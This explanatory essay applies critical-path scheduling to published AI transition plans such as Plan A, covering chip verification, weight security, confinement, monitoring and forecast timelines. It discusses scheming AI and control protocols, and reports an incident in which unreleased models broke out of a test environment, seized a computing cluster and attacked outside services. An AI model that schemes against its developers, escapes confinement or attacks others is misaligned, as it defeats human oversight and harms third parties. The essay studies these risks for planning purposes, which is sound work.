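# Critical-path dependencies in AI transition plans when timelines shorten

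## Why the order of steps matters in a plan for powerful AI

A transition plan is a published proposal for the steps that would take the world safely from today's AI to AI far more capable than people. Existing plans disagree about who should build the most powerful systems and how fast, but their steps depend on one another in much the same way. An inspector cannot monitor a data centre before someone has found it, and a regulator cannot weigh evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. The order of the steps therefore matters, and it matters more as the timeline (the time people expect to remain before AI reaches a stated level of capability) shortens.

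The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as the group behind a 2025 report predicting dire outcomes from AI development, has proposed an unusually detailed plan. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, presents its recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, lays out the steps, very few of which could be reordered. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side may audit. They then raise the permitted capability level together, pause at about the level of top human geniuses, and set those systems to work on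 alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up, a list of research still to do, names these alternatives to Plan A: an indefinite halt to frontier progress, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international project that all others stay well behind. Plan A and these alternatives draw on a common set of layers.

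### The layers of a plan

Safety work at AI companies deals most directly with the technology. It includes interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If it succeeds, this research could help a developer learn whether a model that behaves well in tests does so for the right reasons. The findings can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can also rest on other grounds, and Plan A's rests mainly on confining the AI to data centres that it could not leave even if it tried.

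Security protects the results of that work from thieves and saboteurs. It especially protects a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a scale of security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It requires special buildings, hardware and staff practices, so a company cannot put it in place quickly when a threat appears.

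National law lets a government inspect its own companies, demand evidence from them and stop them. International agreement extends limits to rivals abroad, but trust is the difficulty. Verification means checking that another party keeps to the agreed rules, if possible without seeing its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of locating chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips can carry hardware that proves their location remotely.

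In automated AI R&D, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This could shorten a timeline abruptly, because human researchers would no longer limit the speed of progress. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI may take over work on better algorithms relatively early. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, above all of automated AI R&D. Plan A includes pacing. 80,000 Hours' interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists a ban on rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability among the plan's four principles.

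### The claim

The claim examined here is that a plan given half the time may deliver much less than half the safety. When time shrinks and the slowest step isn't finished, the later steps that depend on it fail too, even those whose own work is simple. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) comes close to this view, warning that under the shortest credible timelines, with some laboratory leaders forecasting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, many of the preparations it recommends "may not mature in time".

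The claim applies only where the dependencies are hard, meaning that one step cannot begin, or has no value, until another is finished. Often a cheaper, cruder or more intrusive substitute can do the job of a step that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart, for example, judge that many of the ideal verification technologies are not yet feasible, but they remain hopeful because physical inspection can often do the same job if governments will accept it. A plan may therefore be able to work around its slowest step, even if that step looks essential on paper, though doing so will cost money, expose secrets or reduce confidence.

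### A kitchen as a schedule

The critical path method expresses the claim as a calculation. It needs a list of activities, the duration of each, and which activities must finish before others can start.

Suppose a household wants a new kitchen. Settling the design takes 1 week. A workshop then takes 6 weeks to build and deliver the cabinets. Meanwhile, an electrician and a plumber need 2 weeks in the bare room, and a painter follows for 1 week. The fitter then needs 2 weeks, but can't start until the cabinets have arrived and the room is painted.

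The forward pass works from the start of the plan to find the earliest time each activity can begin and end. Each activity begins when the last of its predecessors ends. The design is ready at the end of week 1, so the cabinets arrive at the end of week 7, while the wiring ends in week 3 and the painting in week 4. The fitter needs both the cabinets and the painting, so fitting starts after week 7 and ends at the end of week 9.

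The backward pass works back from the finish to find the latest time each step can start. To finish at 9, the fitter must start at 7, so the cabinets and the painting must both be complete by then. The painter can start as late as 6 and the electrician as late as 4. Two activities follow the design. The workshop has the earlier deadline for starting, at 1, so the design cannot slip at all. A step's float is how far it can slip without making the plan miss its deadline, and it equals the latest start minus the earliest start.

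| Activity | Depends on | Duration (weeks) | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Settle the design | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B. Build and deliver cabinets | A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| C. Wiring and plumbing | A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| D. Painting | C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| E. Fit the cabinets | B, D | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

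The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps. Here it is A, B and E, which take 9 weeks in total, so the kitchen can't be finished sooner than that. The electrician and the painter share 3 weeks of float, so if the electrician uses all of it, the painter has none.

Now suppose that relatives announce a visit at the end of week 7. This is the needed-by date, the date by which something must be working to be of use. For an AI safeguard, it may be a level of AI capability instead of a date. The backward pass now starts from week 7, so the fitter must begin at week 5, the workshop at −1 and the design at −2. Those three steps have a float of −2 weeks. Negative float means that a step is already late, and here the household should have begun two weeks ago. Wiring and painting still have a week to spare. On the day of the visit, the room is painted but the cabinets are still in their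 boxes, through no fault of the fitter, because the design began too late.

The household has several options, each with a counterpart in AI planning. Crashing means spending more to shorten a step. The cabinets are a long-lead item, a step that must start early because money can shorten it only a little. Suppose a surcharge cuts the wait from 6 weeks to 5. Fast-tracking means starting a step before the one it depends on is finished, and accepting the risk of rework. Ordering the cabinets from a rough sketch on the first day saves the week of design, but they may not fit. Doing both brings the cabinets in at week 5 and finishes the kitchen at week 7, with no time to fix a mistake. The household could also use a table and a borrowed stove as a substitute. Pacing means moving the deadline without changing the work, in this case by having the relatives come two weeks later. The relatives would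 have to agree to this, and in the case of AI, so would rival companies and states.

Spending on the slowest step also helps only up to a point. Even if the workshop had the cabinets in stock, the design, wiring, painting and fitting would still take 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 weeks, because the critical path would then run through the wiring.

### Where the method came from

The method dates from the late 1950s. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, recall that Morgan Walker began working on scheduling at the chemical company DuPont around Christmas 1956, and that James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, joined him the next month. Walker and Kelley called the longest sequence of jobs the "main chain". The term "critical path" came from the US Navy, which began a parallel project in January 1958 to track progress on the Polaris submarine missile, working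 with the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile maker Lockheed. The Navy's technique became known as PERT. Kelley and Walker had not heard of it before early 1959, and believed the Navy's team had worked independently.

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) reports that only about 10 per cent of the jobs were critical in DuPont's first live test of the method, on a $10 million chemical plant. Of 156 items awaiting design or delivery, only seven could delay the project, and the company's ordinary schedulers had overlooked three of them. The computer analysis also showed that the project could finish two months earlier at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1 per cent rise in variable direct cost, because only the few critical jobs needed to be sped up. Experienced people had a poor sense of which steps determined the completion date,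 and there is no obvious reason why people planning a long list of AI safety measures, with far less experience to go on, should have a better one.

Construction is an easier case than AI because a company building a plant knows its completion date and can usually choose a feasible one. Kelley and Walker assumed a completion date no earlier than the earliest feasible one, so their equations could not produce negative float, where an event's latest acceptable date falls before its earliest possible one. The U.S. Navy could not count on having a feasible date, and its *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) provides for such events. AI transition plans are in the Navy's position or a worse one, since their deadline is unknown and nobody chose it.

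The other difficulty is estimating durations. The Navy's team conceded that research is hard to schedule because it is intellectual work with few precedents, and its results keep forcing changes of plan. They asked engineers for an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*, and took (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6 as the expected duration. If the kitchen workshop gave 5, 6 and 13 weeks, the expected time would be (5 + 24 + 13) / 6 = 7 weeks. This is a week more than the most likely time, because the pessimistic time is much further from it than the optimistic time is. The formula summarises the engineers' judgement and cannot improve on it. That judgement may be good for a factory part, but for a scientific problem that nobody has solved, such as reading a model's aims from its internal workings, even the pessimistic figure is a guess.

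### Planners who already reason this way

Writers on AI policy seldom draw such networks, but several sort their proposals by the same logic. Scher and Thiergart ask which verification mechanisms governments could put in place quickly, given the political will, and which need early work or "significant serial time". Serial time, which a critical path measures, is time that must pass in sequence however many people are available. Their list of mechanisms to start early includes tamper-proof processors that monitor AI chips, a data centre that rival states would all trust, records of where chips are, and strong security for model weights. Several of these have lead times of years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) adds a political reason to start early: research now can lower the costs and security worries that might otherwise put states off an agreement.

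The first SL5 standard focuses on requirements that a company must plan for years ahead, such as facilities and hardware, and leaves much else for later revisions.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) examines a range of plans that involve a halt and grades each intervention as required, maybe required or helpful for each plan. It also grades each intervention's technical readiness. "Required" corresponds to a hard dependency. "Maybe required" covers, among other cases, functions that planners could fulfil in more than one way, so a substitute may exist. The grades don't include durations, so they aren't enough to work out a critical path, but they show how firm the dependencies are, which is the easiest part of the network to get wrong.

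Pacing AI development would buy time for every other step, but rivals who distrust each other will want verification before they slow down, and verification takes time to build. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years. One option, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, is for Plan A to start as a crude, hurried stopgap deal and grow into a mature regime. This would depend on two hostile governments accepting the crude version, which is a political question rather than a scheduling one.

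Waiting can also make a step in an AI plan harder, unlike in the kitchen example, where the electrician's job stays the same size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of AI models as well as their training. It also estimates that the minimum size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, to keep the same check on AI capabilities, falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, if the threshold were 9,000 chips today, it would be 1,000 in two years, and inspectors who started then would have many more, and much smaller, sites to find.

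## Drawing the dependencies in a published plan

A plan for AI is written as prose, sometimes as a story, so the reader has to work out which steps depend on which. The kitchen example started with a list of jobs whose order was already known.

### From prose to arrows

The first step is to list the plan's deliverables, meaning things that someone could check are finished, such as a register of AI chips, a signed agreement or a monitoring device in a data centre. "Better coordination" is not a deliverable, because nobody could name the day it was finished. The next step is to identify what must exist before work on each deliverable can start, or before its result is useful. An arrow then runs from each prerequisite to the deliverable that depends on it.

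The dates in a plan are a poor guide to its dependencies. Plan A is told year by year, so it has to put events in some order even where the plan doesn't need one. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after governments give AI systems some authority in 2040. Astral Codex Ten explains that this short gap is only for narrative flow, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them have it. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, passes on a related complaint from Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, that readers can't easily tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism.

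Some arrows are hard dependencies. Others record a preference: planners would rather finish one step first because that is cheaper, safer or easier to defend politically, but they could reverse the order if they had to. Still other steps don't depend on each other but need the same people, chips or political attention, so one has to wait. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their notes on the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, mention a proposed rule for dividing one such shared resource, which would require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and leave 20 per cent for research. Adding staff or chips can end a resource conflict, and planners can change their preferences, but neither removes a hard dependency.

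Three questions help distinguish a hard dependency from a preference: whether anyone has ever done the later step without the earlier one, whether the earlier step has a substitute, and what is lost by using that substitute. For example, rival states can limit some weapons without admitting each other's inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers with no inspectors on each other's soil, and used satellites to count the launchers instead. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, and the 1972 agreement put no cap on warheads. On-site inspection of missiles came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons.

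History is less helpful for AI because nobody has yet done most of the steps. The lack of a precedent doesn't show that a dependency is hard, so planners have to rely more on the questions about substitutes. The answers can depend on the goal. Harack finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some international agreements on AI, while others would need major investment in new verification equipment. The arrow from new hardware to an agreement is therefore hard for some agreements and absent for others. If the new hardware would take too long to develop, a planner can ask whether a different agreement would do.

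### Plan A as a network

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 under the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". Nearly everything in it depends on an agreement between the United States and China, which the scenario places in 2029. Seven steps follow.

| Step | What must come first | How firm is the arrow? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint control of new chips | The agreement | Hard for joint control, but not for national control | Export controls and chip tracking by one country |
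| 2. Locating existing chips | The agreement, for inspections abroad | Partly hard | Sales records and satellite images |
| 3. Moving chips to audited sites | Step 2 | Hard, chip by chip | Fitting devices to existing data centres |
| 4. Installing monitoring | Working devices and access to the sites | Hard | Inspectors, with a halt to all new training |
| 5. Raising a shared capability ceiling | Steps 1, 2 and 4 | Hard | Continuing the halt |
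| 6. Pausing near top human level | Step 5 | Hard by definition | Pausing at a lower level |
| 7. Alignment research by the paused AIs | Step 6 and secure confinement | Hard for confinement, disputed for the AIs' help | Human researchers with more time |

The two governments can control new chips and search for existing ones at the same time, since neither job depends on the other, though both will need the same inspectors. Neither job is much use alone. A register of existing chips soon goes out of date if factories can sell new ones in secret. As Astral Codex Ten notes, something like the proposed control of chip sales is already in place, so a country can restrict sales without waiting for a treaty. The treaty would add tighter limits and give both countries a place in the auditing.

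Nobody can move a chip before finding it, but the chips already found can be moved while the search continues. The search also doesn't have to find every chip. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of existing chips that the two governments could trace at 98.5 per cent. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a Japanese consultancy's guide to the scenario, points out that this figure comes from the blog post. In the scenario itself, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. A reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's own modelling, which found that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence of it. These figures are close enough for drawing the network. How much a cheat could do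 with the missing chips matters more, and it sets one of the plan's deadlines.

Monitoring looks like the step most likely to hold up the others, since the monitoring devices would take a year or two to get ready. In Hamamoto's account of the scenario's first year, the plan gets round this by starting with cruder checks. Large owners of chips declare their purchases and sales, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop, but people can keep using existing models. Meanwhile, the two sides fit devices to each other's data centres to confirm that no new training is taking place. A halt can therefore begin before the devices are ready, if both governments accept lower confidence and no new models while the crude arrangement lasts. A shared ceiling can't begin this way, because auditors need some means of telling permitted training runs from forbidden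 ones.

Even the international agreement, which comes first in the network, may not have to. In the scenario, American analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president goes to Beijing before limiting the companies at home. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. The reasoning is that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress slows China's too. If that is right, the arrow from agreement to national limits reflects a preference rather than a dependency. The risk is that China does not slow down, in which case the United States loses some of its lead and China has less reason to sign.

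### A circle in the network

Plan A relies on AI systems at the level of top human geniuses to solve alignment, but relying on such systems seems unsafe until somebody has solved alignment. The arrows between these steps therefore form a cycle. A schedule can't contain a cycle, because the forward pass can't calculate a start date for any step in it. The planner has to split one of the steps or find a substitute, and Plan A does both.

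At first, the plan relies on confinement instead of alignment. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices as they come and go. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the confined systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alignment research then has two stages. The first uses whatever help the confined systems can give, and aims only to make them trustworthy enough to do honest research. Once that succeeds, the main effort can begin, using tens of billions of researcher-years.

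Drawing the circle this way also explains the pause. None of these barriers would contain a superintelligence, so they work as a substitute only while the AIs stay near human level. A government that skipped the pause to save time would also lose the confinement. According to Hamamoto's summary, the case for safety by confinement begins to reach its limits even during the pause.

It is less clear whether alignment research needs genius-level AI, since people do such research today without it. Kokotajlo argues in the interview that AI is needed for speed. Human researchers alone probably wouldn't succeed even in a decade, whereas a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might plausibly do so in a few years. Human researchers are therefore a substitute, but a slower one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, objects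 to the arrow for another reason. In a reaction quoted by Zvi, he expects humans who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. If so, governments could finish every earlier step on schedule and the last step could still fail. The network can show whether a step has everything it needs to begin, but people have to judge separately whether the work will succeed.

### The time limits that Plan A sets itself

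Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. In practice, the pause can last only as long as the conditions that support it, and Astral Codex Ten names three ways those conditions could fail.

The AI agreement might break down. START and its successor New START, the main treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. But Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the governments should plan to get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two.

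A cheat might also catch up using hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need somewhat more than a decade to reach runaway progress. Replying to a reader under Zvi's post, a member of the Plan A team estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about 50 per cent that the deal dissolves or is significantly degraded by then. On these numbers, politics is much more likely than cheating to end the pause early, so a planner with an extra year of effort available should probably use it to preserve the deal.

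The remaining limit is cheaper training. As chips and algorithms improve, an academic laboratory's hardware will eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. Anyone could then be hiding one, and inspectors could no longer offer much assurance. Astral Codex Ten expects this to take a few decades. Plan A tries to delay it by limiting progress in algorithms while letting the supply of chips grow, because algorithms, unlike monitored data centres, can leak to a secret project. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, thinks this is far too weak. The critic argues that as long as researchers can publish freely, somebody will probably find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another reader answered that the plan does include significant attempts to slow such research. If the critic is right, this limit could arrive before the other two, and a more complete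 register of large data centres would not delay it.

The growing supply of chips creates a further problem, which Tom Davidson has called "dry tinder". If the deal collapses after several years, the race resumes with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo accepts the point and suggests ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A would therefore build the new data centres where a rival could destroy or capture them. In Hamamoto's account, China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so a government that broke the deal would lose its own new capacity. This safeguard adds a dependency, because Canada and Mongolia would have to agree. Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi also quotes, doesn't expect Canadian voters to accept thousands of Chinese data centres. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a variant that limits chips instead of algorithms. This would leave less computing power for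 a renewed race and be easier to enforce, but algorithms would keep improving.

The plan also has a latest sensible start date. In the discussion of that list, a defender of the plan warns that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI is already doing much of the work of AI development. In the scenario, the governments start about a year before that point. Yet *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives about a 50 per cent chance that companies automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal exists. Any delay in the first step would also shorten the later deadlines, because a cheat would begin from a more advanced position.

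### A plan without governments

Leaving out the agreement makes the network much shorter. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, asks what a company should do if it expects to have AI that can replace a top researcher by 2027 and won't accept more than three months' delay. He assumes no major change in governance and no breakthrough in alignment, so companies must rely on improved versions of the tools they already have. One reader described this as a plan for the case in which governments don't react in time, and observed that it leaves out work that might make them react, such as demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and briefings for senior officials.

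Hobbhahn names two minimum requirements. The company must secure its model weights and technical secrets to at least level 4 on RAND's five-level scale by the time an AI system can replace a top researcher. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, that is, pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its developers.

A company can work on both requirements at once because neither has to wait for the other, but it must meet both. Hobbhahn argues that if a thief can copy the model, most other alignment work loses much of its value, because nobody can guarantee that whoever runs the copy will apply that work. Plan A's two chip measures are related in the same way. A critical path shows only which tasks must wait for others, so it can make a plan like Hobbhahn's look safer than it is, because the chain is short even though the plan has no fallback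 if either requirement fails.

Hobbhahn's plan for meeting the requirement on scheming has a main defence and a backup. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text stays readable and reflects how the model reaches its decisions, the main defence is to monitor it in detail. The backup is control, a set of methods for getting useful work from a model safely even if it is scheming. If the text becomes unreadable or misleading, control becomes the main defence and monitoring becomes the backup.

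### Steps that must all succeed and layers that back each other up

A step that needs all of its predecessors can't start until the last one is finished, and a single failure stops it. If any one predecessor is enough, the step can start as soon as the first is finished, and it is blocked only if they all fail. Adding a requirement to a plan can therefore make it later or more fragile, while adding an alternative can't, except through the money and attention it takes. Both cases look the same on a drawing, with several arrows meeting at a box, so it helps to write "all" or "any" beside the box.

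Plan A's search for chips uses layers of this kind. In Hamamoto's account, investigators start from sales records, which leave about 1 per cent of sales untraced. Satellite images reveal about half of the missing chips. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. A smuggler who kept no records might still be caught because the data centre is visible from above or because an employee wants the reward.

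The layers help because they fail for different reasons. If one cause can defeat all of them, they are in effect a single layer. Hobbhahn concedes that the short-timeline plan mostly stacks different strategies in the hope of reducing the risk, and would prefer strong evidence that the defences have unrelated weaknesses. One experiment would test whether monitors that read only a model's outputs miss the same bad behaviour as simple probes that read its internal activity.

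A shared cause can also lie further back in the network. Both monitoring and control depend on evaluations, the tests that show whether a defence catches what it should. Hobbhahn guesses that building these tests takes at least as much work as inventing the defences. If the tests are late or poor, the company won't know whether either layer works, so having two gives little assurance. To find such a weakness, a planner can follow the arrows back from each layer to where they meet.

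Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 mixes the two structures. As a first line of defence, it uses training and other measures applied to the model itself to keep it from pursuing the wrong aims. As a second, it uses measures in the surrounding system to limit the harm if the model pursues them anyway. The objection is that the plan still depends on a series of conditions and can fail if any one of them isn't met. Even if each condition is more likely than not to hold, it may be unlikely that all of them will.

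The objection is fair, but the number of items on the list overstates the danger. One condition concerns using an early AI system to help align its successors. This could work if developers manage to align the early system, if they could easily spot that it was misaligned, or if it could do the job without being aligned. Any one of these would be enough, so this condition is less fragile than one that can hold in only one way. A critic has to check each condition for such alternatives before counting it as a point of failure. The objection is more constructive as a call for planners to choose some actions because they would still work if the assumptions behind the others proved false.

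### What a detailed plan exposes

Plan A has more steps than either of these plans, so the objection seems to apply to it most. Hobbhahn's first reaction, which Zvi quotes, was that "too many low probability things have to go right". On reflection, Hobbhahn decided that this showed how hard the problem is, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans".

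The AI Futures Project answers this kind of criticism by arguing that most AI policy proposals fail what it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story of the proposal succeeding. This reveals obstacles and side effects that the proposal's supporters hadn't mentioned. *Additional research for Plan A* adds that rival plans mostly stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures, which makes their trade-offs harder to judge and hidden contradictions more likely. A two-page proposal for an international treaty needs inspectors, devices and a way to find chips just as Plan A does, but its readers can't count these dependencies.

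I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes.

The number of conditions in a plan depends on how much the planner has written down as well as how fragile the plan is, so a fair comparison needs both plans at the same level of detail. Exposing these conditions doesn't make any of them more likely to hold.

According to Hamamoto, five of the project's authors put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3 and 15 per cent. Eli Lifland, one of the five, estimates that if governments attempted it from early 2029, the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI would be 72 per cent, against 25 per cent for an all-out race. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but the estimates still place most of the difficulty before the first technical step, in getting two governments to agree.

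Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, says that Plan A is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot on their own. Readers can check this on a drawing of the network by crossing out a step and seeing what the others still achieve. Crossing out the AI-assisted alignment research would still leave the two governments with a verified pause for as long as their deal held. If they had no agreement, they would have only the limits each was willing to impose on its own companies.

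## Setting the date by which each safeguard is needed

A network puts the steps of a plan in order, but the planner also has to know when each one is due. The household in the kitchen example had a single deadline, the day the relatives arrived. An AI transition plan needs more than one, because some safeguards would be useless if they were ready only when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. People often discuss AGI, which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, as if its arrival were the only deadline.

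A company has to protect a model's weights before it has a model worth stealing, because better security can't recover a stolen copy. Verification has to work by the day an agreement takes effect, or each government must take the other's word that it is complying. A safety case has to be ready before the use it covers. Companies usually put a new model to work on their own projects before they release it, so internal use has an earlier deadline than public release. A safety case timed for public release would have come too late for an incident described by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

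### Deadlines as capability levels

Nobody knows the calendar dates, but a planner can define each safeguard's deadline by what AI will be able to do at that point. "Before AI can do most of the company's research" is a usable deadline whether that happens in 2027 or in 2035. The path has four phases for a cautious company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months, has no international agreement to rely on, and will spend most of its lead on safety.

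| Phase | Ends when | What the company needs by then |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | AI triples the labour going into AI R&D | Secure weights, and close monitoring of the AI it uses internally |
| Mitigation | AI could automate AI R&D and safety research | A reliable test for that level, and everything needed to study the model |
| Pause | The company trusts its AI systems enough to hand over the work | A safety case for AI that works without human direction |
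| After the handoff | No set end | People no longer direct the work, so every earlier safeguard must already have done its job |

Tripling the labour means AI helps as much as tripling the number of researchers would. Until then, AI is too weak to be an extreme danger by itself or to speed up safety research very much, but in the second phase it becomes strong enough for both.

The pause has to fit inside the company's lead, so it lasts less than a year and perhaps only a few weeks. Research on the paused model has to happen during the pause because the model doesn't exist before then. Other work should not wait for the pause. If a secure building takes three years to construct, the company must start it during the preparation phase, which has already begun. If governments agreed on a pause, it could last much longer than one company's lead, but verification would have to be ready on the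 first day.

### What the forecasts measure

A planner needs a forecast to turn these levels into dates, and published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different things.

The narrowest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project predicts its arrival in the forecast update that followed Plan A. The project's simplest method uses three estimates. Kokotajlo's are that AI already makes engineers 2 times as fast, that the gain over unaided work (2 − 1 = 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in 2028. With a doubling time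 of 3.6 months, which is one reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. Another author gives a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they wouldn't be proved wrong if a government slowed developers down.

Automating AI R&D means automating the choice of which experiments to run, as well as the programming. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation by 2028. Several AI companies have made this an explicit goal, so such statements are partly plans. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gives a later date, with 2032 as the median year in which AI will have automated more than 99 per cent of AI R&D tasks. Thomas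 Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, made it deliberately conservative by assuming that AI never takes over the last few tasks and that the tasks left to people slow the rest. Kwa puts little weight on the exact year, but thinks that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it on purpose.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expected full AGI, which would match even exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and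 expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Minimal AGI is a poor deadline for weight security because most people can't do AI research, so it could arrive well before AI automates its own development, or after.

The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. It asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives this an 80 per cent chance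 of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The experts' overall chance is therefore about 40 per cent by 2050 and about 20 per cent by 2039. This milestone is the wrong one for a company to plan its security around, because a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years after AI had taken over AI research.

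Definitions don't explain the whole gap. The same panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd, whose own forecasts were higher than most, expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters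 were right, though, that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment. This record is therefore stronger evidence against late dates for AI research than against late dates for the panel's broad milestone.

Forecasters also revise their timelines faster than anyone can construct a building. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the same group's previous model had. Three months later, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

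### Evidence that progress has sped up

The longer dates of December 2025 rested partly on the view that AI wouldn't speed up research much before it could do all the coding. By August 2026 the evidence was mixed. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a steeper trend in capabilities, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

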